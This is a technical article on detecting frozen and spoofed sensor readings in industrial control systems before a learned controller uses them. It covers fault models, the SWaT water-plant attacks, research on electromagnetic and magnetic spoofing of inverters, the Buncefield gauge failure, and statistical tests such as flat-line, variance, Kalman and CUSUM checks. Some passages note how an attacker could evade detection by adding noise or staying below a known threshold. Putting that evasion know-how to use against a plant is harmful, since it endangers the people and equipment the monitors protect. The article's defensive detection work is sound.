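# Detecting Frozen and Spoofed Sensor Readings Before a Learned Controller Acts on Them

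## How sensor readings fail and where a monitor sits

Sensor validation means checking a measurement before a machine acts on it. Engineers have long written checks to reject impossible gauge readings in waterworks, power grids, aircraft and vehicles. These checks now have a new use with learned controllers, which are control policies or decision models, fitted from data, that turn sensor readings into actions such as opening a valve. A learned controller gives little warning of its own when its input is bad. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a neural network can return a wrong output with high confidence.

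Frozen and spoofed readings are especially hard to detect because they can look normal. A frozen reading stays at one value even if the measured quantity changes. A spoofed reading is a false value that someone deliberately introduces, either at the sensor or along the path its data takes.

### From the water to the valve

Suppose a tank holds water 612.34 mm deep, and a learned controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level near a target. A transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical one, sits at the bottom of the tank. It converts the water's pressure, about 6 kilopascals at this depth, into a small voltage. Amplifiers strengthen the voltage and filters remove noise from it. An analogue-to-digital converter then turns it into a whole number of steps. A 14-bit converter covering a range of 1,600 mm has 16,384 steps of roughly 0.1 mm each.

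The sensor sends each reading over a network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. The PLC passes it to the supervisory system and to the historian, a database that logs it with a timestamp. Preprocessing software fetches the reading, fills gaps, smooths the series and rescales it to match the training data, then passes the result to the learned controller.

Each stage can add error, and one formula covers most of it. Let x(k) be the true level at second k. Let b(k) be the bias, the part of the error that persists from one reading to the next, and n(k) the noise, the part that varies at random and averages to zero. With a rounding step q, the reading is

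y(k) = q × round[(x(k) + b(k) + n(k)) / q]

For a level of 612.34 mm, no bias, noise of +0.43 mm and a rounding step of 0.1 mm, the reading is 612.8 mm. Many papers leave out the rounding, but it can make a healthy sensor look frozen. With a step of 5 mm and the same small noise, a healthy sensor on a level of 610 mm would return 610 every second.

### Five faults

A fault is an unintended failure. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) lists nine types, five of which recur throughout the detection literature. The table shows them with illustrative figures for a tank whose true level rises from 600 to 660 mm in ten minutes.

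| Fault | What changes in the formula | What the sensor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | y(k) equals a constant s, whatever x(k) does | 600 mm throughout |
| Bias | b(k) jumps to a fixed value, here +20 mm | 620 rising to 680 mm |
| Drift | b(k) grows with time, here by 0.05 mm a second | 600 rising to 690 mm |
| Erratic | the spread of n(k) grows, here from 0.5 to 5 mm | the true level, give or take about 10 mm |
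| Hard-over | y(k) jumps to the end of the range or past it | 1,600 mm throughout |

A hard-over fault is the easiest to catch, since a simple range check detects it. A stuck value can be much harder to catch, because no single reading looks wrong if the value is within the expected range. *Tureis* (2026), a study of faults in smart-home devices, defines a stuck-at fault by its start time, its duration and its fixed value, which can lie inside or outside the expected range.

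Papers define fault names differently. Jombo and colleagues define drift as a progressive departure from calibration, while *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset, which most engineers would call a bias. A detection rate for drift therefore means little without the formula that defines it.

Feedback makes these errors more harmful and harder to notice. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) studies a device that uses electric current to split water. It models the measured current as the true current plus a fault plus noise, and notes that a control law without fault correction drives the measured current, rather than the true current, to its target. In the tank, with a target of 600 mm and a bias of +20 mm, a working controller holds the water at 580 mm while the display shows the 600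 mm the operator wants. If the reading were stuck at 590 mm, the same controller would keep adding water until the tank overflowed.

### Faults, attacks and values that only look frozen

An attack differs from a fault in that somebody chooses the false values, but the two can have the same mathematical form. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026), on small direct-current power grids, models spoofing as a bias added to each voltage and current reading, just as one would model an ordinary bias fault. The paper also assumes that the attacker can falsify voltage and current together so that the pair imitates the equipment's normal behaviour, which a fault such as a corroded connector is very unlikely to do.

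An attacker who controls the data path can also replace the true readings entirely with a false stream, anywhere between the sensor and the controller. This is a substituted signal. The false readings may vary convincingly, as in replay, where the attacker feeds back readings recorded earlier from the same sensor. They may also stay constant, in which case the log alone may not show whether the transducer has failed or an attacker has replaced its signal.

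The best-known public example comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water plant in Singapore. It filters about 5 US gallons (19 litres) a minute in six stages, from a raw-water tank through ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes 11 days of continuous operation in December 2015, seven of them normal and four with attacks. The team logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, for 946,722 samples in all. The paper lists 36 attacks, 26 of which targeted a single point in a single stage. The dataset's web page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41, so two studies that report results on "all the SWaT attacks" may have used different lists. The normal data also begins with five or six hours of filling empty tanks, which a detector trained on it will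 learn as normal unless someone removes those hours.

In one attack, the researchers tried to make the raw-water tank overflow by shutting off the pump that drains it and holding its level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The substituted reading looked frozen. The data took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. In another attack, they set a different tank's reading to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The PLC ran a pump in response to the apparent surplus, and the real level fell below its low mark while the pump was still running.

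### Where a false value can enter

In SWaT, the researchers altered packets on the network between the supervisory system and the PLCs. Most people have this entry point in mind, and outsiders have reached this layer in recorded intrusions. The pv magazine article *Solar inverters can detect cyberattacks but no one sees the signal* (2026) describes how attackers compromised about 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan in 2024 through a known software weakness.

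Later stages of the path are just as vulnerable. Anyone who can write to the historian can change what the preprocessing software fetches. Preprocessing can also produce false values without an attacker. If the network drops out and the software fills the gap by repeating the last good value, the controller receives a frozen reading even though the sensor is working. Faulty decoding can instead make a reading jump. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* gives the example of an out-of-range reading that the encoding turns into an extreme spike.

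A false value can also enter at the sensor itself, before there is any data to tamper with. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on sensor hardware, describes weaknesses that arise because a sensor is built to respond to one physical quantity within one range, but its parts also respond to other stimuli. It calls these weaknesses out-of-band vulnerabilities and divides them into two types. In an out-of-range case, the stimulus is of the intended kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency. For example, a bright enough light drives an optical sensor to its maximum output, and a microphone picks up ultrasound. In a cross-field case, the stimulus is of a different kind, as when sound disturbs a gyroscope or radio waves shift a voltage reading. The effect may be denial of service, where noise makes the measurement useless, or spoofing, where the measurement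 is wrong but plausible.

Solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, provide the clearest demonstration. In *Hall Spoofing* (2020), Barua and Al Faruque used an external magnetic field to disturb the current sensing of a commercial 140-watt inverter on a scaled-down test grid. Output voltage changed by 31.52%, and real power, the part that does useful work, rose to 3.44 times its former value. The inverter was very small, however, and they tested the attack on a 2.3-megawatt grid only in simulation. In *ReThink* (2024), Yang, Dan and colleagues supplied much of the missing real-world evidence. They used electromagnetic interference to shift voltage and current readings up or down on five off-the-shelf inverters and in a working rural microgrid, which let them shut an inverter down, lower its output or physically damage it. They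 attribute this partly to control algorithms that assume the sensors are reliable and do not check readings for consistency.

These attacks are physically possible, but their frequency outside laboratories has not been measured. In March 2026 Al Faruque told the trade magazine pv magazine that he knew of no reported cases, but thought most such incidents would go unreported. Xiao and colleagues note that many attacks by radiated interference need bulky, expensive equipment at close range and prior knowledge of the particular sensor.

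The effect of a false reading depends on the system around it. Feedback can help. According to Xiao and colleagues, most rapid oscillations in a gyroscope signal have little effect on flight controllers, since they resemble ordinary disturbances. But feedback also acts to correct errors that exist only in the sensor reading, so a camera stabiliser with a false motion reading can shake the camera. If the sensor measures a rate of change, such as turning speed, the errors accumulate. Extra sensors help less if the interference travels along a shared power cable, because it can reach all of them at once.

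### Where to put the check

A monitor checks for such errors and raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are built into the learned model, from external ones, which work independently of it. An external monitor can examine the model's input, internal representation or output, which for the tank are the level readings, the network's activations and the valve commands. Most tests for frozen and spoofed readings examine the input. A shadow model is a second model run beside the deployed one to compare their outputs.

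A monitor's position along the data path also affects what it can detect. A monitor that reads a sensor value at the PLC will miss a false value substituted later, in the historian. A monitor placed directly before the learned controller can check the same value the controller receives, but it has no untouched copy to compare it with. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) runs the detector and the controller as one task, so that nobody can alter the data between them. Cryptographic signatures protect readings only as they cross the network to that task. If a magnetic field distorts the sensor's voltage before the reading is signed, the wrong number still carries a valid signature.

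An alarm also has to reach someone. Charalambos Konstantinou, who studies inverter security at KAUST, told pv magazine that an inverter can check the integrity of its own firmware, but that current communication standards have no place for the result, so the owner never receives it.

### Residuals and thresholds

Many monitors use a residual, which is the measured value minus the value a model predicted for that moment. Suppose the tank has a floor area of one square metre and water flows in at 0.1 litres a second, so the level should rise by 0.1 mm a second. If the model predicts 612.4 mm and the sensor reports 612.8 mm, the residual is +0.4 mm. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) gives the standard rule, which is to raise an alarm when the absolute value of the residual exceeds a threshold set to give a chosen false alarm rate.

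The false alarm rate is how often the test fires when nothing is wrong, per test or per unit of time. The detection delay is the time from the start of a fault or attack to the first alarm. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but lengthens the detection delay. Assume that in normal operation the tank's residuals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, that each second's noise is independent of the last, and that the monitor tests one reading a second. A bias of 1 mm then appears, and the model's prediction does not adjust to it.

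| Threshold | False alarms in normal operation | Average delay in detecting the 1 mm bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 233 a day | 6 seconds |
| 2.0 mm | 5 or 6 a day | 44 seconds |
| 2.5 mm | one in 20 days | 12 minutes |

With a threshold of 1.5 mm, the chance of a false alarm on any one reading is 0.27%, which at one reading per second comes to about 233 false alarms a day. No operator would accept that many, especially if each alarm hands the plant to a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted substitute for the learned one. At 2.5 mm, false alarms are rare enough for operators to take each alarm seriously, but a small bias goes unnoticed for 12 minutes on average. The tails of real residuals seldom follow a bell curve, so engineers cannot just use a formula like this one to set the threshold. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that they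 usually choose it through extensive simulation.

How much detection delay a plant can tolerate depends on the damage an attack can do before it is detected. For that reason, *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, proposes comparing detectors by how their false alarms trade off against the damage an undetected attack could do, instead of by the share of attacks they catch.

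Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause. A level reading that falls below its prediction may mean that the sensor is faulty or that the tank is leaking. Jombo and colleagues call telling these apart the most significant challenge in diagnosing sensor faults. A controller should ignore the reading if the gauge is broken but act on it if the tank is leaking. Checking the size of the residual can also miss a fault entirely. If the gauge freezes while the level is steady, the prediction and reading still agree, so no threshold on their difference will reveal the fault.

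## Frozen readings and low-variance tests

A working sensor rarely returns exactly the same number for long, because noise keeps changing the last digit. When the sensor freezes, this variation often stops, even if the residual stays near zero. Repeated-value tests and variance tests check for this loss of variation. They need only the recent readings of one sensor and no model of the plant, so they take very little computation. Their main weakness is that healthy systems also produce constant readings, which can cause false alarms.

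### What counts as frozen

A reading y(k) is frozen over an interval if it equals a constant s throughout and would still have equalled s if the true level x(k) had been different. An engineer can confirm from a log that the reading stayed constant, but not that it had stopped depending on the level. A constant reading can have at least four explanations other than freezing.

A constant reading may mean that the process really is steady. If every valve on the tank is closed, the level stays at 612.3 mm and a healthy sensor should keep reporting about 612.3 mm. Noise still shows in the last digit if the rounding step is fine, but a coarse step may hide it. When it does, the surest way to tell a steady tank from a frozen sensor is to wait until the level has to change and see whether the reading changes too.

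The sensor may have saturated, meaning the true value is outside its range. A gauge limited to 1,600 mm reports 1,600 mm whether the water is 1,650 or 1,700 mm deep. The reading still shows that the water is at least 1,600 mm deep, and it starts changing again once the water falls back into range. A constant value exactly at a range limit is the usual sign of saturation, although a hard-over fault produces the same value.

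To save space, many data historians log a new value only when it differs from the last logged one by more than a set amount, called a deadband. Software that reads the historian once a second gets the old value repeated until a new one is logged. Suppose a tank's level is steady, the last logged value matches it, the deadband is 2 mm and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. On average, more than four hours will pass before a reading strays far enough to be logged, even though the sensor's own output changes almost every second. A repeated-value test should therefore run on the readings before they reach the historian.

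Finally, software may be repeating the last value to fill a gap in the data. In that case the learned controller's input really is frozen, because nothing that happens in the tank can change it. The controller should therefore treat the reading as frozen, while the technician should check the network rather than the gauge. The timestamp usually shows the cause, unless the software stamps each repeated value with the current time.

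### The repeated-value test

Ocean scientists have documented the repeated-value test in unusual detail. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (U.S. IOOS), a federal programme, publishes manuals of automatic checks for real-time measurements from coasts and rivers. Its *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of Dissolved Oxygen Observations* (2018) describes eleven tests for sensors that measure dissolved oxygen in coastal water. The first, a gap test, fails if the newest timestamp is older than expected, by an hour in the manual's example. It catches a held value that has kept its old timestamp.

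The eighth test, the flat line test, compares the newest reading with the ones just before it. It treats two readings as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance called EPS, which allows for numerical round-off. The newest reading gets a "suspect" flag if the last three readings are equal, and a "fail" flag if the last five are. These counts are examples. Under the manual, operators are expected to choose their own and document the reasons.

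The test never changes a flag after assigning it. If a sensor freezes, the first two identical readings keep their "pass" flags, the third and fourth are marked suspect, and only the fifth fails. A learned controller that rejects failed readings but accepts suspect ones would therefore act on four frozen values. This hardly matters for a slow tank read once a second, but at one reading an hour, which is within the range the manual covers, the fifth identical reading arrives four hours after the first.

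Small changes in EPS can also greatly affect the test. If a gauge rounds to 0.1 mm, an EPS of 0.05 mm counts only identical readings as equal. An EPS of 0.15 mm also counts neighbouring values as equal, which makes false alarms far more common. An EPS of zero disables the test, because a difference of zero is not less than zero.

The manual's printed loop doesn't match its description of the test, so anyone coding from the manual should check both. The description specifies five equal readings, but the loop compares the newest reading with five earlier ones, so it requires six. For the same reason, a suspect flag would need four equal readings instead of three. The printed condition also has no absolute-value signs, so a literal version would flag a steadily falling series.

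Some coastal water contains no oxygen, and a healthy sensor there repeatedly reports zero, so the manual flags repeated zeros as suspect and never as failed. As a result, a broken sensor whose output drops to zero can never get a fail flag from this test. A range check will not catch it either if zero is a legitimate value. U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of Stream Flow Observations* (2018) applies the same test to rivers and notes that a failed sensor may repeat zero, its last valid value or some other fixed output. Any of these repeated values may also be accurate, so operators must decide how to flag them.

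### How often a healthy sensor repeats itself

According to the oxygen manual, three equal readings in a row are "possible but unlikely". The probability depends on the size of the rounding step compared with the noise, and one can calculate it.

Assume that the level is steady at the centre of a rounding step, the noise follows a bell curve, and each second's noise is independent of the last. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of each value the sensor can report. The chance that five readings in a row are all equal is

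P = p₁⁵ + p₂⁵ + p₃⁵ + …

If the rounding step equals the standard deviation of the noise, the sensor reports the central value 38.3% of the time, each of its two neighbours 24.2% of the time and each of the next two 6.1% of the time. The probability that all five readings in a window match is therefore 0.0082 + 0.0016 plus a negligible remainder, or about 1%. A new window ends every second, so a healthy sensor produces roughly 850 fail flags a day, in about 550 separate runs.

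When the rounding step q is small compared with the standard deviation σ, the sum is close to 0.0113 × (q/σ)⁴. Because of the fourth power, finer resolution sharply reduces the chance of a false flag. With a step of a tenth of σ, the chance is about one in a million windows, or one false flag in ten days. The table gives the same calculation for other counts. Its middle row matches the tank, which has a step of 0.1 mm and noise of 0.5 mm.

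| Rounding step as a share of σ | Three equal readings | Five equal readings | Six equal readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,300 a day | 850 a day | 310 a day |
| 0.2 | 320 a day | 3 in two days | one in 9 days |
| 0.1 | 79 a day | one in 10 days | one in 280 days |

The difference between the manual's text and its loop matters because, with a fine rounding step, requiring six equal readings instead of five cuts false alarms by a factor of nearly 30.

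An operator who can't replace a coarse sensor can require a longer run of equal readings before the alarm goes off. With a step equal to σ, 18 equal readings in a row occur by chance about once a year. Waiting for 18 readings instead of five delays the alarm by 13 seconds, which most water tanks can tolerate. The operator can also learn from normal data how long each sensor usually stays at one value.

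This remedy is limited when the sensor's step is much larger than the noise, because the reading then changes only when the level crosses from one step to the next. If the level in a tank rises by 0.1 mm a second, a healthy sensor with a 5 mm step gives the same reading for about 50 seconds at a time. If the level is steady, the reading can stay the same all day.

Real noise also tends to be autocorrelated, meaning that the noise in one second is related to the noise in the second before. This comes from slow ripples in the water, filters in the sensor and software that smooths the readings. Successive readings are then closer together, so exact repeats are more common. If the correlation from one second to the next is 0.9 and the overall spread is unchanged, then with a rounding step of a tenth of σ, five equal readings in a row occur five or six times a day instead of once in ten days.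 The formula for independent noise is therefore best treated as a lower limit on the false alarm rate for a steady process. Counting the runs of equal readings in several weeks of healthy data gives a better threshold.

### Testing for too little variation

A failing sensor's readings may still vary slightly. U.S. IOOS gives the example of a sensor head wrapped in debris, which still responds a little to the surrounding water. The oxygen manual has an attenuated signal test for such cases. It calculates either the standard deviation or the range (maximum minus minimum) of all readings over a chosen period, 12 hours in the manual's example. The newest reading is suspect if the result is below 0.5 milligrams per litre, and fails if it is below 0.1. The test skips zero readings, for the same reason as before.

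An operator should test either the range or the standard deviation, or set a separate threshold for each. The range of a set of readings is never smaller than its standard deviation, so if both share one threshold, the range test won't flag any frozen readings that the standard deviation test misses.

Over the test's 12-hour window, the oxygen in coastal water normally changes by much more than the sensor's noise, so the test partly measures natural variation in the water. It raises an alarm when that variation is missing, whether the sensor is frozen or the oxygen level really is unusually steady. A shorter window can test the noise alone, and the standard statistical method for this is the chi-square variance test.

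Let s² be the sample variance of the last n readings, and σ₀² the variance in normal operation. The test calculates

(n − 1) × s² / σ₀²

If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, this quantity has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Only the lower tail matters for frozen sensors, so the test fires when the quantity falls below a critical value, set so that a healthy sensor triggers the test only with a chosen probability. For 30 readings and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per test, the critical value is 10.99, so the test fires when the variance falls below 10.99/29, or about 0.38, of normal. In the tank, where normal variance is 0.25 mm², that is a standard deviation below 0.31 mm, compared with the usual 0.5 mm.

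A monitor that repeats the test every second with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 86 false flags a day. Many will come in clusters because successive windows share most of their readings.

Window length determines how small a loss of variation the test can detect and how long it takes to detect a complete freeze. The false alarm rate in the table is fixed at 0.1% per test. The last column assumes the sensor freezes at its normal average and the window moves forward every second.

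| Readings in the window | Fires when variance is below | Chance of catching a halved standard deviation, per full window | Typical delay after a complete freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 of normal | 13% | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 0.38 of normal | 96% | 19 seconds |
| 120 | 0.65 of normal | almost 100% | 43 seconds |

A low-variance test detects a freeze late because its window still contains healthy readings from before the freeze. If the sensor freezes one standard deviation from its average, the jump to that value adds more variance, and the 30-reading test takes about 24 seconds to detect the freeze.

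A monitor that only needs to detect complete freezes can use a much stricter threshold with little added delay. Lowering the limit for 30 readings from 0.38 to 0.2 of the normal variance cuts the false alarm rate to about one in a million tests, or one false alarm every 11 days. The typical delay in detecting a complete freeze rises only from 19 to 24 seconds. The stricter test misses most partial failures, but a monitor can run both tests and use the looser one only to call for an inspection.

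Choosing σ₀² is the hardest part in practice. If an engineer measures it while the tank is filling at 0.1 mm a second, the level rises by about 3 mm over 30 readings, which raises the sample variance from 0.25 to about 1.03 mm². Once the inlet closes, the variance of a healthy sensor drops back to 0.25 mm², and the test will raise an alarm in 97% of windows. The test should therefore use residuals, or at least detrended readings.

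Autocorrelation also causes trouble here, because a slowly wandering signal does not show its full spread in a short window. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive readings, the average variance within 30 readings is 58% of the long-run variance, even when the sensor is healthy. Engineers can avoid this problem by taking σ₀² and the threshold from healthy windows of the same length, recorded at the same point in the data path. The recording point matters because a five-reading moving average added upstream later would remove four-fifths of the variance of independent noise, making a working sensor look nearly frozen.

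### Dead signals that still move

Both kinds of test rely on a dead signal being quiet, but noise can enter after the point of failure. Suppose the tank's usual noise of 0.5 mm combines 0.4 mm from ripples in the water with 0.3 mm from the amplifier. The variances add, so the amplifier accounts for 0.09 of the total 0.25 mm². If the transducer jams, the amplifier still adds its noise, and the variance falls only to 36% of normal. The reading keeps changing, so the repeated-value test misses the fault. The 30-reading variance test, with its limit of 38%, catches it in only about six windows out of ten. If all of a sensor's noise came from its amplifier, the variance would not fall.

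Before relying on a low-variance test, an engineer can measure how much a transducer's readings vary when the measured quantity is constant, for instance in a sealed bucket of water. If the readings vary as much in the bucket as in the tank, normal variance is not evidence that the transducer still responds to the water.

Passing both tests is even easier for an attacker. Anyone who can replace the reading with a constant 612.3 mm can also add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. The attack on SWaT that held a tank level at 700 mm added no noise, so a variance test would probably have caught it, provided the healthy reading was noisy enough for the drop in variance to show. A failed variance test is therefore good reason to investigate, but passing is only weak evidence that the signal is real.

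### The gauge at Buncefield

In December 2005, a tank gauge froze at the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead, England, and no one noticed for more than two hours. The depot was filling Tank 912, which held up to 6 million litres of petrol. The tank's servo gauge, which used a small motor to follow the surface of the liquid, sent the level to an automatic gauging system that displayed it in the control room and sounded alarms at three successively higher levels. A separate switch above those levels should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

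The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the joint account by the site's two regulators, found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by "stowing" it, raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody properly identified the cause. The sticking did not appear in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

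The delivery to Tank 912 began at about 19:00 on Saturday 10 December. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008), staff finished a stock check at about 01:30 and reported nothing abnormal. At 03:05 the displayed level stopped rising, with the tank about two-thirds full, but petrol kept arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour. All three gauge alarms used this frozen reading, which was below all their thresholds, so none could sound.

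The independent switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the supplier had not made this clear. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. After a routine test, the lever could therefore stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

Petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board calculated that the tank was full at about 05:20, while the Competent Authority reported that it was overflowing by 05:37. Atkinson (2017), in *Buncefield*, refers to 25 minutes of overfilling, which fits the later time. The different start times also explain why the two bodies' estimates of the spill differ. At the recorded flow rates, which rose to about 890 cubic metres an hour in the last few minutes, 41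 minutes of overflow comes to about 415 cubic metres, or some 300 tonnes, in line with the Board's estimate of over 300 tonnes. An overflow of 24 minutes comes to about 260 cubic metres, in line with the Competent Authority's estimate of over 250,000 litres (250 cubic metres).

The vapour cloud exploded at 06:01. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for days. The accident injured 43 people but killed no one, partly because the nearby industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The French Ministry of Environment's *Explosions followed by fire outbreak at an oil storage depot* (2007) gives an expected total cost of more than €750 million.

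### How soon the flat line became impossible

The filling rate and the tank's capacity are enough to work out how early the reading became implausible. At 550 cubic metres an hour, a tank of 6,000 cubic metres gains 9.2 cubic metres a minute, or 0.15% of its capacity. The level in an upright cylinder rises by the same share of its height, so if the tank were 15 metres tall, for example, the petrol would rise by about 23 mm a minute.

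A crude gauge that could detect only changes of at least 1% of the tank's height would therefore have to move within seven minutes, and one that could detect 0.1% would have to move within 40 seconds. Even if the petrol had arrived at half the recorded rate, the crude gauge should have moved within about 13 minutes. The reading froze at 03:05. By 03:20, two hours before the tank overflowed, it could be right only if petrol was leaving the tank about as fast as it was arriving.

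The published figures are slightly inconsistent. At that rate, a tank that was two-thirds full at 03:05 would not have filled until about 06:40. Either the tank was closer to three-quarters full when the gauge stuck, or its capacity was somewhat below 6 million litres. Neither correction changes the 15-minute result by much.

Nobody in the control room could do this sum, because the pipeline belonged to a different operation and the supervisors could not see its flow rate, or even whether it was running. The Competent Authority notes that they could in theory work out the flow from how fast a tank was filling, but on this tank that speed came from the stuck gauge. Tanks could also fill from the pipeline while supplying road tankers, so a steady level could be normal during filling. The gauging system had a single screen, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four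 others. Supervisors normally relied on the alarms to know when a tank was getting full.

A repeated-value test on one-second readings would have flagged the gauge within seconds. It would probably also have flagged every idle tank on the site, because undisturbed petrol can stay at one level for hours. Supervisors who received these flags all night would soon have ignored them. The test would have been more useful as a record, because managers could have counted the flat lines during deliveries and seen that this gauge was sticking about once a week.

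The test needed evidence that the tank was filling, and the gauging system's database already contained it. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board found that the database showed the inlet valve open. It also showed the tank's temperature still rising after the level reading froze, because the incoming petrol was warmer than the petrol already there. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the inlet had been open for 15 minutes without any change in level would have done so at about 03:20. It would sometimes have raised false alarms, when road tankers were drawing petrol at the same rate, but a supervisor could have checked that with a phone call. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level was inconsistent with the filling data, but the site had not upgraded.

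## Readings that contradict the expected state of the process

A check that the level rises while the inlet is open would have flagged Buncefield's frozen gauge. Such checks predict what a sensor should read and test whether the actual reading differs from the prediction by too much or for too long. They can catch false readings with normal-looking noise, which repeated-value and variance tests miss. However, they need a model of the process, and a poor model either raises false alarms or hides real faults.

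### Where the expected value comes from

The simplest predictor is a physical balance. For a tank with floor area A,

predicted level = previous level + (inflow − outflow) × time / A

The balance holds only if the flow meters are right and all water enters and leaves through the metered pipes. The "previous level" can be either the last reading or the last prediction. If it is the last reading, a sudden bias of 20 mm produces one residual of 20 mm and then none, because every later prediction starts from a biased reading. Using the last prediction keeps the bias visible, but errors in the flow meters add up. In a tank with a cross-section of one square metre that fills at 0.1 litres a second, a 1% error in the inflow adds 3.6 mm of error an hour.

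A Kalman filter is a compromise between the two. It keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it by a fraction of each residual. Let x be the estimate and P the variance of its error. Let R be the variance of the sensor noise, and Q the variance of whatever the balance misses in one second, such as small unmetered flows. Each second the filter does four things:

1. It predicts the level, x⁻ = x + 0.1 mm, and the variance of that prediction's error, P⁻ = P + Q.
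2. It computes the residual, r = y − x⁻, and the variance the residual should have, S = P⁻ + R.
3. It computes the gain, K = P⁻ / S, which is the fraction of the residual to accept as real.
4. It updates the estimate to x⁻ + K × r and its variance to (1 − K) × P⁻.

With the tank's usual noise of 0.5 mm, R is 0.25 mm². If Q is 0.01 mm², the gain settles at 0.18 and the standard deviation of the residual at 0.55 mm. If the current estimate is 612.3 mm and the filter predicts 612.4 mm for the next reading, a sensor reading of 612.8 mm gives a new estimate of 612.47 mm.

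The standard filter assumes a linear model and independent noise of known variance. Its estimate gradually moves toward a false reading. After a sudden bias of 1 mm, the average residual shrinks by 18% a second, to 0.14 mm after ten seconds. An error that keeps growing, however, leaves a lasting residual. If the gauge freezes while the tank fills at 0.1 mm a second, the residual settles at −0.55 mm, which is one standard deviation.

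Regression on correlated sensors predicts a sensor's reading from other sensors rather than from its own history. An engineer fits an equation such as ŷ = a + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ to past data, where u₁ and u₂ might be the readings of a second level gauge and the outlet pressure. A bias in the sensor therefore stays in the residual for as long as the bias lasts. The method assumes that the other sensors are accurate and that their relation to this one has not changed.

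Neural predictors take recent readings from many sensors and output the next value of each. They can capture relations that nobody has written down, but they depend on training data that covers the conditions the plant will meet. In conditions the training data didn't cover, the prediction may be badly wrong, and the network doesn't flag the error. A digital twin, which is a simulation run alongside the plant, can also supply expected values.

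### Deciding when a residual is too large

The usual first step is to divide the residual by its standard deviation, giving z = r/√S. A three-sigma limit raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3. The chi-square test extends this to several sensors at once. It collects their residuals in a vector r, with covariance matrix S, and computes

g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

For m sensors with bell-curve noise, g has a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. With one sensor, g is z², and a threshold of 9 is again the three-sigma limit. With two sensors, the threshold must rise to 11.8 to keep the same false alarm rate of 0.27% per test.

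The covariance matrix lets the test account for how the sensors' residuals vary together. Suppose the residuals of two gauges normally have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations high, the test statistic g is 4.4 and the readings pass. If one is two standard deviations high and the other is two standard deviations low, g is 40 and the test raises an alarm, even though neither residual exceeds its own three-sigma limit.

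In this form the test judges each moment separately, so it is slow to detect a small error that persists. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. One sum watches for high readings and another for low ones:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k)

The alarm sounds when either sum exceeds h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the engineer wants to detect. With k = 0.5, a healthy sensor's sums tend to fall by 0.5 per reading, so they keep returning to zero. If the residual shifts by one standard deviation, one sum rises by 0.5 per reading on average and passes h = 5 after about ten readings. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed noise.

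| Steady shift in the residual | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the three-sigma limit and large ones slightly slower, so many engineers run both. When the gauge in the filling tank freezes, its reading has no noise, so the residual settles at −0.55 mm and never reaches the three-sigma limit of 1.66 mm. CUSUM raises an alarm after about 18 seconds.

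At one reading a second, the tests in both columns raise a false alarm every six to eight minutes, which is far too often. Raising h to 10 cuts this to about one every 20 hours, and the CUSUM still detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 20 seconds. A simple limit with the same false alarm rate would have to be set at 4.3 standard deviations and would take about 40 minutes to detect the same shift. An attacker who knows either threshold can still avoid detection by staying below it.

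The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can also decide that a sensor is healthy. It adds up how much better a shift of δ standard deviations explains the readings than no shift does:

L = previous L + δ × (z − δ/2)

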